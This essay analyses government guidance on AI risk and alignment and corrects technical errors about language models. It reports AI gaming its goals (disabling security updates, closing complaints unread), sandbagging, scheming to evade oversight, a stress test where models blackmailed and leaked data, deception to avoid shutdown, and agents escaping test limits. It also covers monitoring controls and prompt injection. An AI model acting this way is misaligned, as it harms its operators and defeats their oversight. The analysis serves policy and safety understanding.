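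| Sensitive or inappropriate context | Models can repeat toxic training material "if not properly guided" | Data, and the people who guide the model |
| Domain expertise | Models are not experts and cannot replace professional advice | The model, and users who rely on it |
| Real-time information | Many models cannot reach the internet or data outside their training set | The system's design |

The list omits risks from attackers, which the Playbook covers under security. It has no entry for staff who trust a system too much, although the entry on domain expertise comes close. Almost every item concerns the quality of an answer or the cost of getting one. None concerns actions a system might take, even though the Playbook describes agents a few paragraphs earlier. A department that used the list to assess an agent would check what the agent writes but might not check what it can delete, send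 or buy.

The source of a risk determines who can reduce it. If bias comes from training data, the obvious remedy is better data, but a department that buys access to a commercial language model cannot change what the developer trained it on. The EDPS gives such a buyer more options. It says bias can also come from algorithms, from the people who develop or use a system, and from the way they monitor it. Suppliers try to reduce bias, but the EDPS says institutions know their own business best and should test the system with inputs typical of their work. In its example, translators report that a speech recogniser makes far more errors with some accents than with others. The developer traces the problem to a gap in the training data, and the institution considers refining the model with its own recordings.

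The EDPS's advice on hallucination is weaker. The EDPS treats false output as a matter of data accuracy, so much of its advice is about checking datasets and getting assurances from suppliers about how they collected and labelled their data. Yet it accepts that a model trained on representative, high-quality data may still produce false information about people. Only its recommendations to monitor the output and to stop using a system that cannot stay accurate address errors that better data would not prevent.

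The Government of Canada gives more attention to what happens after a system launches. It warns, under the heading "automation drift", that staff may gradually stop questioning an agent, that the agent may move beyond its intended scope, and that its output may get worse as data, tools or settings change. Better training data would do little to keep staff questioning the agent, and a department could pass every check on the Playbook's list at launch and still have all three problems within a year.

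### What researchers found when they coded the texts

Close reading of a few documents can exaggerate whatever the reader was looking for. Researchers have therefore used content analysis, sorting passages by theme to compare larger sets of guidance.

In a 2024 study, Beltran, Ruiz Mondragón and Han compared the risks listed in generative AI guidelines from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom with those that scholars had identified. The countries shared concerns about information leakage, data privacy, security and public trust. Most of these concern information reaching the wrong people, which made sense when officials were most likely to use generative AI through a public chatbot. The study predates both the Playbook and Canada's guide to agents, so its results describe the first generation of guidance.

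Weerts found similar priorities in the United States and the EU. Her sample included executive orders from five American states, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI with its two supplementary documents, internal guidelines and strategies from the European Commission and the EU's Court of Justice, and the AI Act. She obtained some of the EU guidelines through requests for access to documents. She sorted the measures into four regulatory approaches: direct commands, risk prevention, experimentation, and requirements for organisations to plan and manage their own use.

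All four approaches appeared on both sides of the Atlantic, and neither side banned generative AI outright. Among the stricter commands, Kansas told its staff not to assume that output was "truthful, credible or accurate", and the European Commission told its staff never to copy a public chatbot's output directly into public documents or rely on one for critical and time-sensitive work. The most prominent shared concerns were confidentiality and discrimination. Weerts left out the EDPS's first guidance on generative AI because it focused on data protection, so the privacy concerns in her results cannot simply reflect a privacy regulator's remit.

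Weerts also found that the documents omitted legal certainty, the principle that authorities must act consistently so that people can plan around the law. Hallucinations and incoherent output make that consistency harder to achieve, for example if two people with the same circumstances get different answers about what they are entitled to. The documents also omitted environmental impact, although Britain's Playbook does list sustainability among the limitations of AI. Weerts calls her study exploratory, and President Trump revoked one of the documents in her sample, Biden's order, two weeks after her article appeared.

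The largest comparison, *Trust Issues* (Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco, 2024), covers research papers as well as ten national policy documents from Australia, Canada, Japan, the UK and the US. To be selected, a policy document had to come from a high-level institution, give guidance on developing or using AI, and substantially discuss ethical or trustworthy AI. The researchers marked up these documents by hand in Dedoose, a text analysis program, and drew 19 themes from them instead of starting with a fixed list. Six terms appeared consistently: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency.

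For the research side, the researchers used software to identify about 2.3 million AI papers published between 2010 and 2021. Of these, 322,209 mentioned at least one term related to trustworthy AI in the title or abstract, with the terms taken mainly from a NIST risk framework. They also reviewed the 50 most cited papers from 2021 for each of 13 terms, 650 in all. AI researchers wrote most often about reliability, robustness, safety, security and bias. Accountability, one of the most frequent terms in the policy documents, came last. In 2021 it appeared in 276 papers, compared with 14,812 for reliability.

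Toney-Wails and colleagues conclude that policymakers and researchers focus on different aspects of trustworthy AI but do not seriously disagree about what the terms mean. The difference in focus is probably real, but their method may exaggerate it. A paper counted as mentioning accountability only if it did so in its title or abstract, while a policy document could mention it anywhere in its many pages. The research papers also date from no later than 2021, before ChatGPT was released, whereas some of the policy documents date from 2022 and 2023.

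The five governments may list the same concerns because they are repeating the OECD's recommendation on AI, which all five adhere to. The New Zealand Government builds its guidance on the same OECD principles. The researchers also deliberately chose close allies of the United States, which makes the agreement less surprising.

The OECD's *Generative AI experimentation in government* (2026) systematically reviewed official guidelines from 14 countries, along with academic literature and case studies, to see how governments put ethical principles into practice. It found that guidelines were widespread but "highly fragmented and uneven", which led to excessive caution in some cases and inconsistent practice in others. Few governments systematically measured performance, impact or compliance.

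The two studies are compatible, because countries can agree on a principle and still differ on how to apply it. For example, all five countries that Toney-Wails and colleagues studied call accountability important, but only Canada and the UK set out who is accountable when a government body uses AI. In Canada it is the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme, or a named substitute. The British guidance gives data protection officers direct responsibility for managing data risks.

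### What counting risks in texts cannot show

A count of themes in official guidance depends on which themes the researchers choose to count. Toney-Wails and colleagues describe Australia's ethics framework as designed to make the use of AI "safe, secure, and reliable". Their 19 themes include security but not safety or reliability, which were among the most common terms in the research papers. A reader who saw only the list of themes might conclude that the governments had ignored safety and reliability.

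A word can also mean different things in different texts. The same researchers read the 50 most cited papers that mentioned bias and found that nearly two-thirds used the word in a technical sense unrelated to discrimination. About a third of the papers on reliability were about using AI to make something else more reliable, such as a tunnel-boring machine. A keyword search would have counted all of these papers as research on trustworthy AI.

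Even a correct count of risks does not show how a document explains them. The UK Government's Playbook mentions hallucination in several places. Under security, it lists hallucination as a threat alongside data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read. The principle on managing a system over its life treats hallucination as a fault to monitor, like drift. The list of limitations describes it as a result of how a model generates text. A researcher counting risks would simply record hallucination as present, but the three passages suggest different answers to an official deciding whether it is a job for the security team, the team that runs the service or the person reading the answer.

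Counting texts also shows little about what officials do. According to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), 35 of 36 countries use AI in at least one area of government, but limited internal records of where they use it make governance harder. Without such records, researchers would have to find the systems before they could compare the guidance with practice.

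## Where alignment concerns appear in official guidance and where they are missing

Public bodies discuss alignment mainly in documents for security specialists, legislators and AI developers. General guidance for staff and its glossaries mostly leave it out, even where the guidance describes agents that choose their own steps. The fullest treatments are a House of Lords Library briefing for a debate on 8 January 2026 and *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other security agencies and published in May 2026.

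The table compares those two with three documents for wider audiences. A document counts as covering an idea if it explains it in any words, because an official can learn that an agent may take harmful shortcuts without seeing the term "specification gaming".

| Document | Version | Misaligned goals | Specification gaming | Deception by a model | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POST's glossary | January 2024 | No entry | No entry | No entry | No entry |
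| UK Government's Playbook | February 2025 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| House of Lords Library's briefing | For a debate on 8 January 2026 | Defined | Described as "goal misspecification" | Explained | Explained in two forms |
| Government of Canada's guide to agents | Open to regular updates | Described | Described as "shortcuts" | Not among its three main challenges | Not among its three main challenges; asks for an external off switch |
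| Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance | May 2026 | Explained | Defined, with an example | Explained | Not named; recommends limits and human approval |

### What the Playbook covers instead

The UK Government's Playbook uses the word "align" only in its everyday sense, as when it tells officials to align procurement with ethics. It does not discuss models that pursue the wrong goal, mislead their testers or resist correction anywhere from the ten principles to the case studies in the appendix.

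Two passages in the Playbook come close to raising alignment concerns. One repeats an earlier policy paper's description of AI systems as "adaptable" because they can find new ways to meet the objectives that people set. Specification gaming is the same ability with an unwelcome result. For example, an agent told to reduce the number of open complaints might close them unread. The Playbook presents the ability as a feature of AI and doesn't mention such cases. The other passage, in a section on user research, recommends human feedback for tasks that are "difficult to specify but easy to judge", which is a good short explanation of why developers cannot simply write down what they want. But the passage doesn't mention that a model trained on people's judgements can also learn to produce work that only looks right to them.

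The security chapter has no obvious place for such behaviour, because it divides the risks into those of using AI and those of adversaries using AI. Most risks in the first group, such as poisoned training data and hidden instructions, involve an attacker, a leak or a false output. But if a department asks an agent to cut storage costs and the agent deletes the backups, there is no attacker or leak, and everything the agent wrote may be true. The chapter does link to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, but only in one line of a reading list.

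Some of the Playbook's rules would limit the damage anyway. A person must review any action that is destructive or hard to reverse, such as sending emails or modifying records, and teams should plan for having to switch a system off. However, the UK Government justifies the review mainly by the danger that hackers will subvert the model. An official whose agent reads only the department's own files might reasonably conclude that nobody can subvert it and that the review is a waste of time. An official who knew that an agent can also go wrong without an attacker would still see a reason for the rule.

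Two British glossaries, from the Government Analysis Function and POST, have no entry for alignment, although POST's defines superintelligence, a far more speculative idea. POST's entry on reinforcement learning explains that developers reward a system for "correct" strategies and punish it for "wrong" ones. It could have added in one more sentence that a system may find a way to earn the reward without doing the task. The House of Lords Library recommends POST's glossary at the end of its briefing, but a peer who looked up "misalignment" or "loss of control" there would find neither.

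### How the definitions differ

Of the official definitions of alignment, the one in NIST's glossary separates the issues best. It quotes the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who distinguishes the technical problem of how to build values or principles into a system so that it reliably does what it should from the normative problem of which values or principles those should be. A department that uses an agent to work through a backlog of benefit claims faces both. The technical problem is to ensure that the agent processes the claims instead of just marking them as processed. The department also has to decide whether the agent should start with the oldest claims or the poorest claimants, which is a normative question that engineers cannot settle for it.

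The American defence lexicon has two entries, and the more general one is better. The Chief Digital and AI Office defines alignment as a measure of whether models represent human preferences or values in their behaviour and outputs. The office took this definition from a list of keywords for BIG-bench, a collection of tests that Google researchers created, which may be why it calls alignment a "measure". Readers could conclude that a model has an alignment score they can ask a supplier for.

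The second entry, for "alignment problem", is much narrower. It describes AI responses that do not match people's "moral or aesthetic preferences", possibly because the system optimises for tractable answers to complex social problems. This explanation usefully suggests that a system may pursue what is easy to optimise instead of what people care about. But the definition treats alignment as a matter of ethics and taste. If a logistics agent met its delivery target by recording late deliveries as on time, few officers would describe the fault as moral or aesthetic. The office also files both entries under ethics and governance, so staff who read only the security entries will miss them.

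The lexicon entry cites Brian Christian's 2020 book *The Alignment Problem* but gives his name as "Brian Christiansen". This small error suggests that nobody checked the entry against the book.

The House of Lords Library gives members a fuller explanation. It defines misalignment as behaviour that conflicts with human intentions or values, which covers the false delivery records as well as ethical failings. It says that developers may set an objective that leads a system to pursue goals they did not intend, and that a misaligned system may scheme, meaning that it achieves its goals by evading human oversight. The system may do this through deception, for example by "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly on a test to hide what it can do.

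The briefing's example only partly fits this chain. The Library illustrates badly specified goals with a stress test in a fictional company, in which autonomous models resorted to blackmail, leaked sensitive information and disobeyed commands. But the researchers had given the models harmless business goals, and the problem was mainly the means the models chose. This matters to officials because it implies that wording the goal carefully may not be enough and that the department also has to limit what an agent can do.

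Governments address alignment concerns most fully in texts for developers. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models lists loss of control among four systemic risks for providers of the most capable models to assess. The second version of China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, from September 2025, includes preventing loss of control among its principles. Both texts are for people who can change how a model is trained, which few government departments can do.

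### The joint guidance from six security agencies

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* was written for governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure by two agencies from the United States and one each from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its stated scope includes risks from how agents behave as well as from attacks on them. It is the most detailed official account of alignment for organisations that use AI without building it.

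The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort the risks of AI agents into five groups. Alignment belongs to behaviour risks, in which an agent may act unexpectedly, cause harm or become exploitable. Of the other four, privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs, and design risks arise when developers set it up insecurely. Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools, and accountability risks come from the difficulty of tracing who or what caused an action.

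The agencies explain specification gaming with the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime. The agent might disable security updates because installing them requires a reboot. It would meet its goal, but the organisation might not notice the missing updates until somebody exploits an unpatched flaw. The agencies also warn that an agent may take a goal to extremes if nobody enforces limits, or misread an ambiguous instruction.

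The agencies describe deception carefully in places. They write that agents can act in ways "humans would interpret as sycophantic or deceptive", which avoids any claim about what the system intends. They explain that designers optimise agents for performance on key tests, and that agents may behave differently when under evaluation, or even when no evaluation is active. In the next paragraph they make a stronger claim, that some systems have shown a capacity for "strategic deception", such as misrepresenting their actions to avoid being shut down or concealing a security flaw they found. The agencies cite no study for this and don't say whether it happened in a laboratory or in ordinary use, so a reader can't tell how likely it is in a deployed product.

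The worked scenarios are more conventional, and none shows an agent gaming its goal or deceiving its operators. Each of the five groups has one scenario, and the first three depend on a malicious person. In the scenario for behaviour risks, an insider asks an agent that installs software patches to apply one and also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. That is a failure of access control, since the agent did what someone asked. The other two scenarios concern a coordination flaw that spreads between agents and an error that nobody can trace. Even the section headed "Rogue agents" is about agents that an attacker has compromised.

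This emphasis reflects the general position of the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, who write that AI systems "are fundamentally IT systems" and that organisations should handle their security within existing cyber security frameworks. A good argument for this is that limiting an agent's access works whatever the cause of the trouble. An agent without permission to change the update settings cannot disable updates, whether a hacker or a badly chosen target prompts it to try. Departments also already have security teams, budgets and procedures for reporting incidents, whereas they would have to build a separate discipline from nothing.

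The argument is weaker for detection. Security monitoring looks largely for signs of an intruder, such as a stolen password or activity at an odd hour. When the uptime agent switches off updates, it uses its own credentials and a permission somebody gave it. The agencies partly concede this when they write that governance designed for human actors does not always transfer well to autonomous agents.

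Several of their recommendations do go beyond ordinary security. Operators should:

- give an agent explicit "do-not-do" rules along with its objective
- compare its active objectives with an approved baseline before it acts
- look for discrepancies between what it says it intends and what it does
- check its reports against system logs, using several independent monitoring systems
- keep it from writing to the logs, and hold any request to delete them until a person approves
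- decide for themselves when human approval is necessary, instead of leaving the agent to decide

The agencies also suggest having redundant agents validate one another's outputs. This offers less assurance if all the agents run on the same model, because they may share the same fault.

The agencies also recommend adversarial testing and reward modelling to detect specification gaming. In reward modelling, a second model learns to score behaviour, and the agencies advise including security constraints in the score. They direct this advice to developers and vendors, and most departments could not follow it themselves. A department that buys a finished agent can ask whether the supplier did.

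The guidance ends with System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method better suited to accidents without an attacker. Engineers start with the losses they want to avoid, map who or what controls each part of a system, and ask which control actions could lead to those losses. The method can find a danger even if every component works as designed, as in the uptime example. The agencies recommend it because risks often come from interactions between components, which engineers can miss if they inspect each component separately.

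The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners acknowledge that reliable validation of agents can be "nearly impossible", because test results may change with small differences in wording and tests may only partly capture real conditions. They therefore tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This advice is consistent with the evidence they describe, but it comes late for some readers, since they note at the start of the same document that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and support "mission-critical capabilities".

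### Canada's version for ordinary staff

The Government of Canada warns its employees in one sentence, under "misaligned task execution", that even when a prompt seems clear, an agent can optimise for the wrong objective, pursue shortcuts or automate steps that require judgement. Employees can understand and act on this warning without knowing how developers train models.

The guide lists this challenge alongside two others, unintended interactions between systems and weak auditability, but its two case studies illustrate the others better. In the first, an agent for drafting replies begins closing cases, largely because of how the ticketing software handles certain actions. In the second, an agent follows instructions someone hid in a document. Readers are likely to remember the cases better than the list, so an example of an agent that did the wrong thing purely to reach its target would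 have helped.

The practical advice is still sound. Employees should define an agent's purpose narrowly, test it with "worst case" inputs and add a human check before it sends, spends, publishes or updates anything, unless the effect is minor and easy to reverse. The Government of Canada also asks departments to plan for fatigue among the people doing these checks. The UK Playbook calls for meaningful human control but gives no comparable advice on staffing it.

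### Asking a minister to define loss of control

On 20 February 2026 an MP asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology how it defines AI loss of control and whether other departments share the definition. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied on 5 March without giving a definition or addressing whether departments share one. He wrote that many experts take seriously the possibility that unintended behaviour could lead to loss of control over advanced AI. He described research at the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and the Alignment Project, which is distributing up to £27 million for research. He also said the government would legislate where the evidence showed serious gaps.

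The wording appears to come from Narayan's earlier reply of 17 December 2025, which opened with nearly the same sentences. That reply was to an MP who had asked about mitigating the risks of AI that evades human control. The sentences were relevant to that question, but they do not answer a request for a definition.

The minister's text also resembles a stronger passage by the AI Security Institute. A member of the Lords quoted the institute's December 2025 report in a speech that Westminster Brief reproduced. The report said that unintended behaviour could in a worst case lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". The March answer omits the adjectives and the words "worst-case scenario", so a reader learns less about the severity of the risk and how remote the institute considered it.

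Definitions of loss of control were already available. The House of Lords Library had explained the term two months earlier, following the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which the countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit had commissioned. The government had also paid the research organisation RAND to study how to prepare for loss-of-control incidents. RAND's report, published in July 2025, recommended that governments and developers agree on a clear, shared definition and on criteria for detecting loss of control. The MP was in effect asking whether the department had followed that advice.

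The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes between active and passive loss of control. In the active form, an AI system undermines human control, either because somebody designed it to or because it is misaligned. In the passive form, people stop overseeing AI systems properly. They may trust automated decisions too much, competition may push them to automate more than they can supervise, or the system's decisions may be too fast or complicated for anyone to follow.

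Narayan's answer refers to AI's "ability to evade human control", which describes only the active form. A department is more likely to encounter the passive one. For example, a benefits office might have used an automated system for five years and no longer employ anyone who can assess a claim by hand. If the system began making serious mistakes, managers could not switch it off without stopping payments. Under the broader definition, the office would have lost a good deal of control even though the system had not evaded anybody.

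Without an agreed definition, officials will also struggle to assess the risk. In February 2026 the MP Iqbal Mohamed asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. To estimate how likely these are, the register's compilers would first have to decide whether the benefits office counts as loss of control.

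### Whether staff guidance should cover alignment

A writer of staff guidance could defend leaving alignment out. Most civil servants use AI to draft and summarise, and they cannot change what a model learned in training. The serious risks are also uncertain. In January 2026 the House of Lords Library reported that experts agreed current systems could not undermine human control, but disagreed about when, if ever, active loss of control would become a significant risk. Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, raised the subject cautiously in October 2025, citing "the risk of hype and scaremongering". Guidance also has limited space, and each page on a distant danger may distract readers from a common one, such as pasting confidential material into a public chatbot.

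An incident later in 2026 weakened this defence. In a letter dated 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Narayan for an update on several issues. The first was that OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test in July.

An agent could exceed its intended limits even in routine work, though the incident does not show that an agent for booking meetings is likely to escape. Suppose a team tells an agent that it is editing a test copy of a database, but the agent is connected to the live one by mistake. It may carry on despite signs that the records are real. The best protection here is the ordinary security on which the six agencies rely, since a properly isolated agent could not reach the live records.

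But if the isolation fails, the outcome depends on how the agent behaves, and telling the agent where it is does not restrict what it can reach. An official who knew only the Playbook's security chapter would have little reason to expect this problem, because it involves neither a hijacked agent nor a false answer to a user's question.

How much a reader needs to know about alignment depends on their job. Someone who asks a chatbot to shorten a letter needs little beyond the usual advice to check the result. Someone responsible for an agent with access to records or payments needs to know that it may reach its goal in a harmful way. They would then specify what the agent must not do as well as what it should achieve, and read the system's logs instead of relying on the agent's own account. They would also treat a passed test as weaker evidence, because the Australian Signals Directorate warns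 that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations. The UK Government tells teams to "fully test the product before deployment" without mentioning this limit.

Because some alignment claims are uncertain, it is better to separate them from the established ones than to omit them all. Researchers have already observed models using harmful means to reach harmless goals, as in the stress test that the House of Lords Library described, but a catastrophic loss of control remains a forecast. Staff guidance can state the observed behaviour plainly and leave most discussion of the forecast to other kinds of document, such as foresight papers. The DRCF, a forum in which several British regulators cooperate, has already published one, *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), which says at the start that it aims to foster debate and does not indicate any regulator's policy.

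Lack of space is the least convincing reason for leaving out alignment concerns. The UK Government's Playbook includes an example of a banking chatbot that hackers persuade to tell jokes in the style of a pirate, and Canada's warning about misaligned tasks is only one sentence long. The word "alignment" may not be worth including, since officials already use "aligned" for budgets, policies and procurement plans. Readers would understand "the agent may meet its target in a way you did not want" without a glossary.

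## Mistakes about how language models work

Guidance that names the right risks can still explain the technology wrongly and lead officials to look for those risks in the wrong place. Four statements in the UK Government's Playbook and three in POST's glossary misdescribe how large language models work. An eighth is in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which advises judges and their staff.

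The grades in the table depend on what a reader would expect after reading each statement. A harmless simplification is inexact, but the reader's expectations are still about right. A misleading statement is true under some interpretation, but the obvious interpretation creates a wrong expectation. A false statement describes something that does not happen, though it may do little harm if nobody would act on it.

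| Statement | Source | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A model presents the likeliest response | UK Government | Misleading |
| Generative AI learns from "carefully selected" data | UK Government | Misleading |
| Language processing removes stop words and cuts words to their stems | UK Government | False for LLMs |
| The model behind ChatGPT learned from 300 billion words | POST | Harmless simplification |
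| Models learn parameters from the model's size | POST | False, with little consequence |
| Open-source means that the code is available | POST | Misleading |
| Hallucination is a security threat | UK Government | Misleading |
| Chatbots remember every question and can use it to answer other people | Courts and Tribunals Judiciary | False, though the advice is sound |

### The likeliest response

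The UK Government's Playbook says that an LLM evaluates the probability of potential responses, then "selects and presents the response that is likeliest to be the right fit". This wrongly suggests that the model scores a list of complete answers and takes the top one. The model outputs probabilities for the next token only, and the program around it picks one and repeats the process. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, far too many for any computer to score.

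Picking the most likely token at each step can miss the most likely answer. Suppose an answer has two tokens. The first is A, with a probability of 0.6, or B, with 0.4. After A, the second is C or D, with 0.5 each. After B, it is E, with 0.9, or F, with 0.1. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, which is 0.36 for B then E, but only 0.30 for A then C or A then D. Picking A first because it is the more likely first token therefore misses the most likely answer.

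| Answer | First token | Second token | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| A, D | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| B, E | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| B, F | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

The most likely complete answer is B, E. A program that always picks the most likely next token never produces it, because it starts with A and ends with an answer whose probability is only 0.30. Sampling can produce any of the four answers. It produces B, E in only 36 per cent of runs, and B, F in 4 per cent.

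Lowering the temperature does not help here. At a temperature *T*, the program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling. At 0.5, the chance of starting with A rises from 60 to 69 per cent, and the chance of getting B, E falls from 36 to 30 per cent, reaching zero only when the temperature is zero.

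Beam search comes closer to what the UK Government describes. It keeps several partial answers at once and compares their total probabilities. In the example, a search that kept both A and B would find B, E. OpenAI's researchers used beam search for some tests in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the model GPT-3, but they kept only four partial answers at a time. Chatbots ordinarily sample instead, partly for style. The Chief Digital and AI Office notes in its lexicon that always taking the most probable token tends to produce less natural sentences.

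An official who believed the Playbook would assume that the model's first answer was its best and see no point in asking again. The UK Government uses the same idea to explain hallucination, which it attributes to models "returning the most likely output". But a model can give a false date in one run and not in the next. If it always returned the most likely output, a question would produce the same false statement every time or never, and one test would be enough to find out which.

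The statement is still partly right, because a model's output favours probable text over true text. Some other official descriptions make this point more accurately. The government's early guidance for civil servants, which described a model as "probabilistically choosing words", was more accurate than the Playbook that eventually replaced it. The Government Analysis Function describes a model as exploring connections to generate "the most relevant and plausible output", which keeps the superlative but does not suggest a choice between finished answers. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary repeats the Playbook's mistake when it calls a chatbot's output "the most likely combination of words", but its list of common terms is better, explaining that LLMs learn to predict the next word "or part of a word".

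### Carefully selected data

The UK Government says generative AI learns from "specially curated" and "carefully selected" data. For GPT-3, OpenAI began with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and kept 570 gigabytes, a little over 1 per cent. Software chose which pages to keep by comparing them with texts the researchers considered good. The researchers then removed near-duplicates, added books and Wikipedia, and decided how often each source should appear. Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered web text.

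People carefully chose the sources, the filter and the proportions, but they could not have read more than a tiny part of the text. They also tried to remove passages that overlapped with the tests they planned to give the model. A bug left some in, and the researchers did not retrain the model because doing so would have cost too much.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), another British public body, has been franker about this. In a passage quoted by the compliance news site GRIP, the NCSC wrote that the volume of data makes it "not possible to filter all offensive or inaccurate content at ingest".

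Developers may also have reason to filter their training data less in future. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether filters help. They took a random sample of Common Crawl containing about 670 million tokens and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1 per cent of it. They trained models of several sizes on each version, often repeating the same text many times, and measured how well the models predicted text from other collections. The smallest models did better when trained on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample. Models with at least 330 million parameters did best when trained on the unfiltered sample, if training went on long enough. These larger models even improved when the researchers added web pages with the words shuffled into random order.

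Filters will probably remain useful for some time. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on an unfiltered archive of 240 trillion tokens might start to work better than training on a standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. By the formula they use, that is roughly three million times as many as GPT-3's training took. Their main measure, how well a model predicts text, is also narrow, because a model that does this well may still repeat falsehoods. But if they are right, "carefully selected" will become a less accurate description of training data as computing power grows.

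The UK Government contradicts the phrase in the second principle of its Playbook, where it warns that training data "may include biased or harmful materials". An official who read only the passage on generative AI might assume that somebody had checked the facts a model learned from, and ask a supplier fewer questions about them. A similar sentence in the Playbook about machine learning in general is good advice. If a department trains a small model on 5,000 labelled letters, its staff can and should look at those letters.

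### Words, tokens and parameters

The Playbook's section on natural language processing (NLP) lists steps including "stop-words removal, stemming or lemmatisation". Stop words are very common words such as "the", "of" and, on many lists, "not". Stemming cuts words to a root, so that "appealed" and "appealing" both become "appeal", and lemmatisation replaces them with their dictionary form. These steps suit older programs that sort documents by topic, which can tell that a letter is about parking fines without using its grammar. But the UK Government calls LLMs "a subset of NLP" and doesn't mention that they skip these steps.

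An LLM needs stop words, such as "the", and word endings in its training text. It could hardly learn to write "the" if its developers had removed the word from all that text. GPT-3 used "reversible tokenization", meaning that a program can turn the tokens back into exactly the original text, which would be impossible if an earlier step had removed words. One of the filters that Mohri and colleagues tested keeps a web page only if it contains at least two stop words, since a page without any is unlikely to be ordinary English prose.

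The Playbook's passage accurately describes many older systems that departments still use, but it is false of LLMs. The steps it lists could make "The claimant is not entitled to payment" and "The claimant is entitled to payments" identical. An official who thought LLMs worked this way might write prompts as strings of keywords and leave out the "not", "unless" or "only" that an instruction depends on.

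The mistakes made by the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) matter less. Its glossary states that the model underlying ChatGPT 3.5 learned from "300 billion words obtained from internet text". The same sentence appears in a longer POST briefing, *Artificial Intelligence: An explainer* (Gajjar, 2023), which cites a BBC Science Focus article, *ChatGPT*. The article reported that the model had learned from 570 gigabytes of data or, "to be even more exact", 300 billion words.

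*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports both numbers for GPT-3, but they measure different things and neither is a word count. The filtered web text was 570 gigabytes, or about 400 billion tokens. GPT-3 processed 300 billion tokens during training, including repeats. That is roughly 225 billion words by the Chief Digital and AI Office's rule of thumb that 100 tokens are about 75 words of English. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and ChatGPT launched on its successor, GPT-3.5.

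This simplification is harmless, because nobody would use a chatbot differently after learning the right number. The difference between words and tokens matters more for budgets, because suppliers often charge by the token. A department that expects to process 75 million words should plan for about 100 million tokens. POST's choice of source is more worrying than the number. The BBC Science Focus article also wrongly says that ChatGPT "continues to learn" as it predicts words. POST could have used the OpenAI paper, which was freely available.

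POST also writes that LLMs "learn parameters from factors such as the model size and training datasets". Training does set the values of the parameters from data, but a model's size is the number of its parameters, which developers fix before training starts. OpenAI, for example, trained eight versions of GPT-3, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. The Chief Digital and AI Office distinguishes between parameters, which are values that an algorithm learns, and hyperparameters, which are settings that the developer supplies. POST's statement is false, but it seems unlikely to lead to a bad decision. At worst, a reader might think that a model gains parameters as it learns.

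### What "open-source" leaves out

According to POST, open-source often means that "the underlying code used to run AI models is freely available". This definition works for ordinary software, whose code determines what it does. But the code that runs an LLM is mostly a general procedure for multiplying numbers, and the model's behaviour comes from its parameters. Someone with only the code has an untrained network that outputs gibberish. The American defence lexicon is clearer, and explains under "parameter" that releasing a model's parameters can let anyone with suitable computers run it.

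Many models called open-source are really open-weight, meaning the developer has published the weights but not the training data. A department can run and test such a model on its own machines, but it cannot find out what the model was trained on. An official who relied on POST's definition might take the label as proof that outsiders can examine the whole system, and never ask the supplier which parts are public. The definition also makes one policy debate hard to follow. Gajjar reports that some experts worry that open-sourcing the most capable models could help people attack national infrastructure. That debate is mainly about weights, because code alone would give an attacker very little.

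In *Munir v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, a 2026 ruling of the UK's Upper Tribunal, Judge Fiona Lindsley warned lawyers against putting client documents into "open-source" tools such as ChatGPT, according to Legal Futures' *Solicitor faces probe after putting client documents into ChatGPT*. She contrasted them with "closed source" tools such as Microsoft Copilot, which in her view do not make information public. She seems to have used the terms in a further sense, with "open-source" meaning open to anyone and "closed source" meaning that data stays within an organisation. ChatGPT is closed source in the usual sense, because OpenAI does not publish the weights of the models behind it.

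An official who followed the judge's wording could choose the riskier tool. An open-weight model can run on a department's own server without sending anything to an outside company, while Microsoft also offers a free public version of Copilot. The Law Gazette describes the ruling more precisely, giving "private instances" of Copilot as the example of a closed system.

### Hallucination as a threat

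The UK Government lists hallucination among the threats specific to AI, alongside data poisoning, prompt injection and perturbation attacks, in which someone makes small changes to an input so that the model misreads it. The other three need an attacker, but models hallucinate even without one. The Chief Digital and AI Office puts hallucination under performance and evaluation, and poisoning and prompt injection under security.

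A department that followed the Playbook's grouping might take a passed security test as a sign that the answers are accurate. The grouping has some basis, because models that write software sometimes invent the names of code packages, and an attacker can publish harmful code under an invented name and wait for somebody to install it. The UK Government also asks for checks that responses are accurate, which is the right remedy whichever team carries them out. The list is misleading mainly because it implies that keeping attackers out would prevent inaccurate answers.

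### Text typed into a public chatbot

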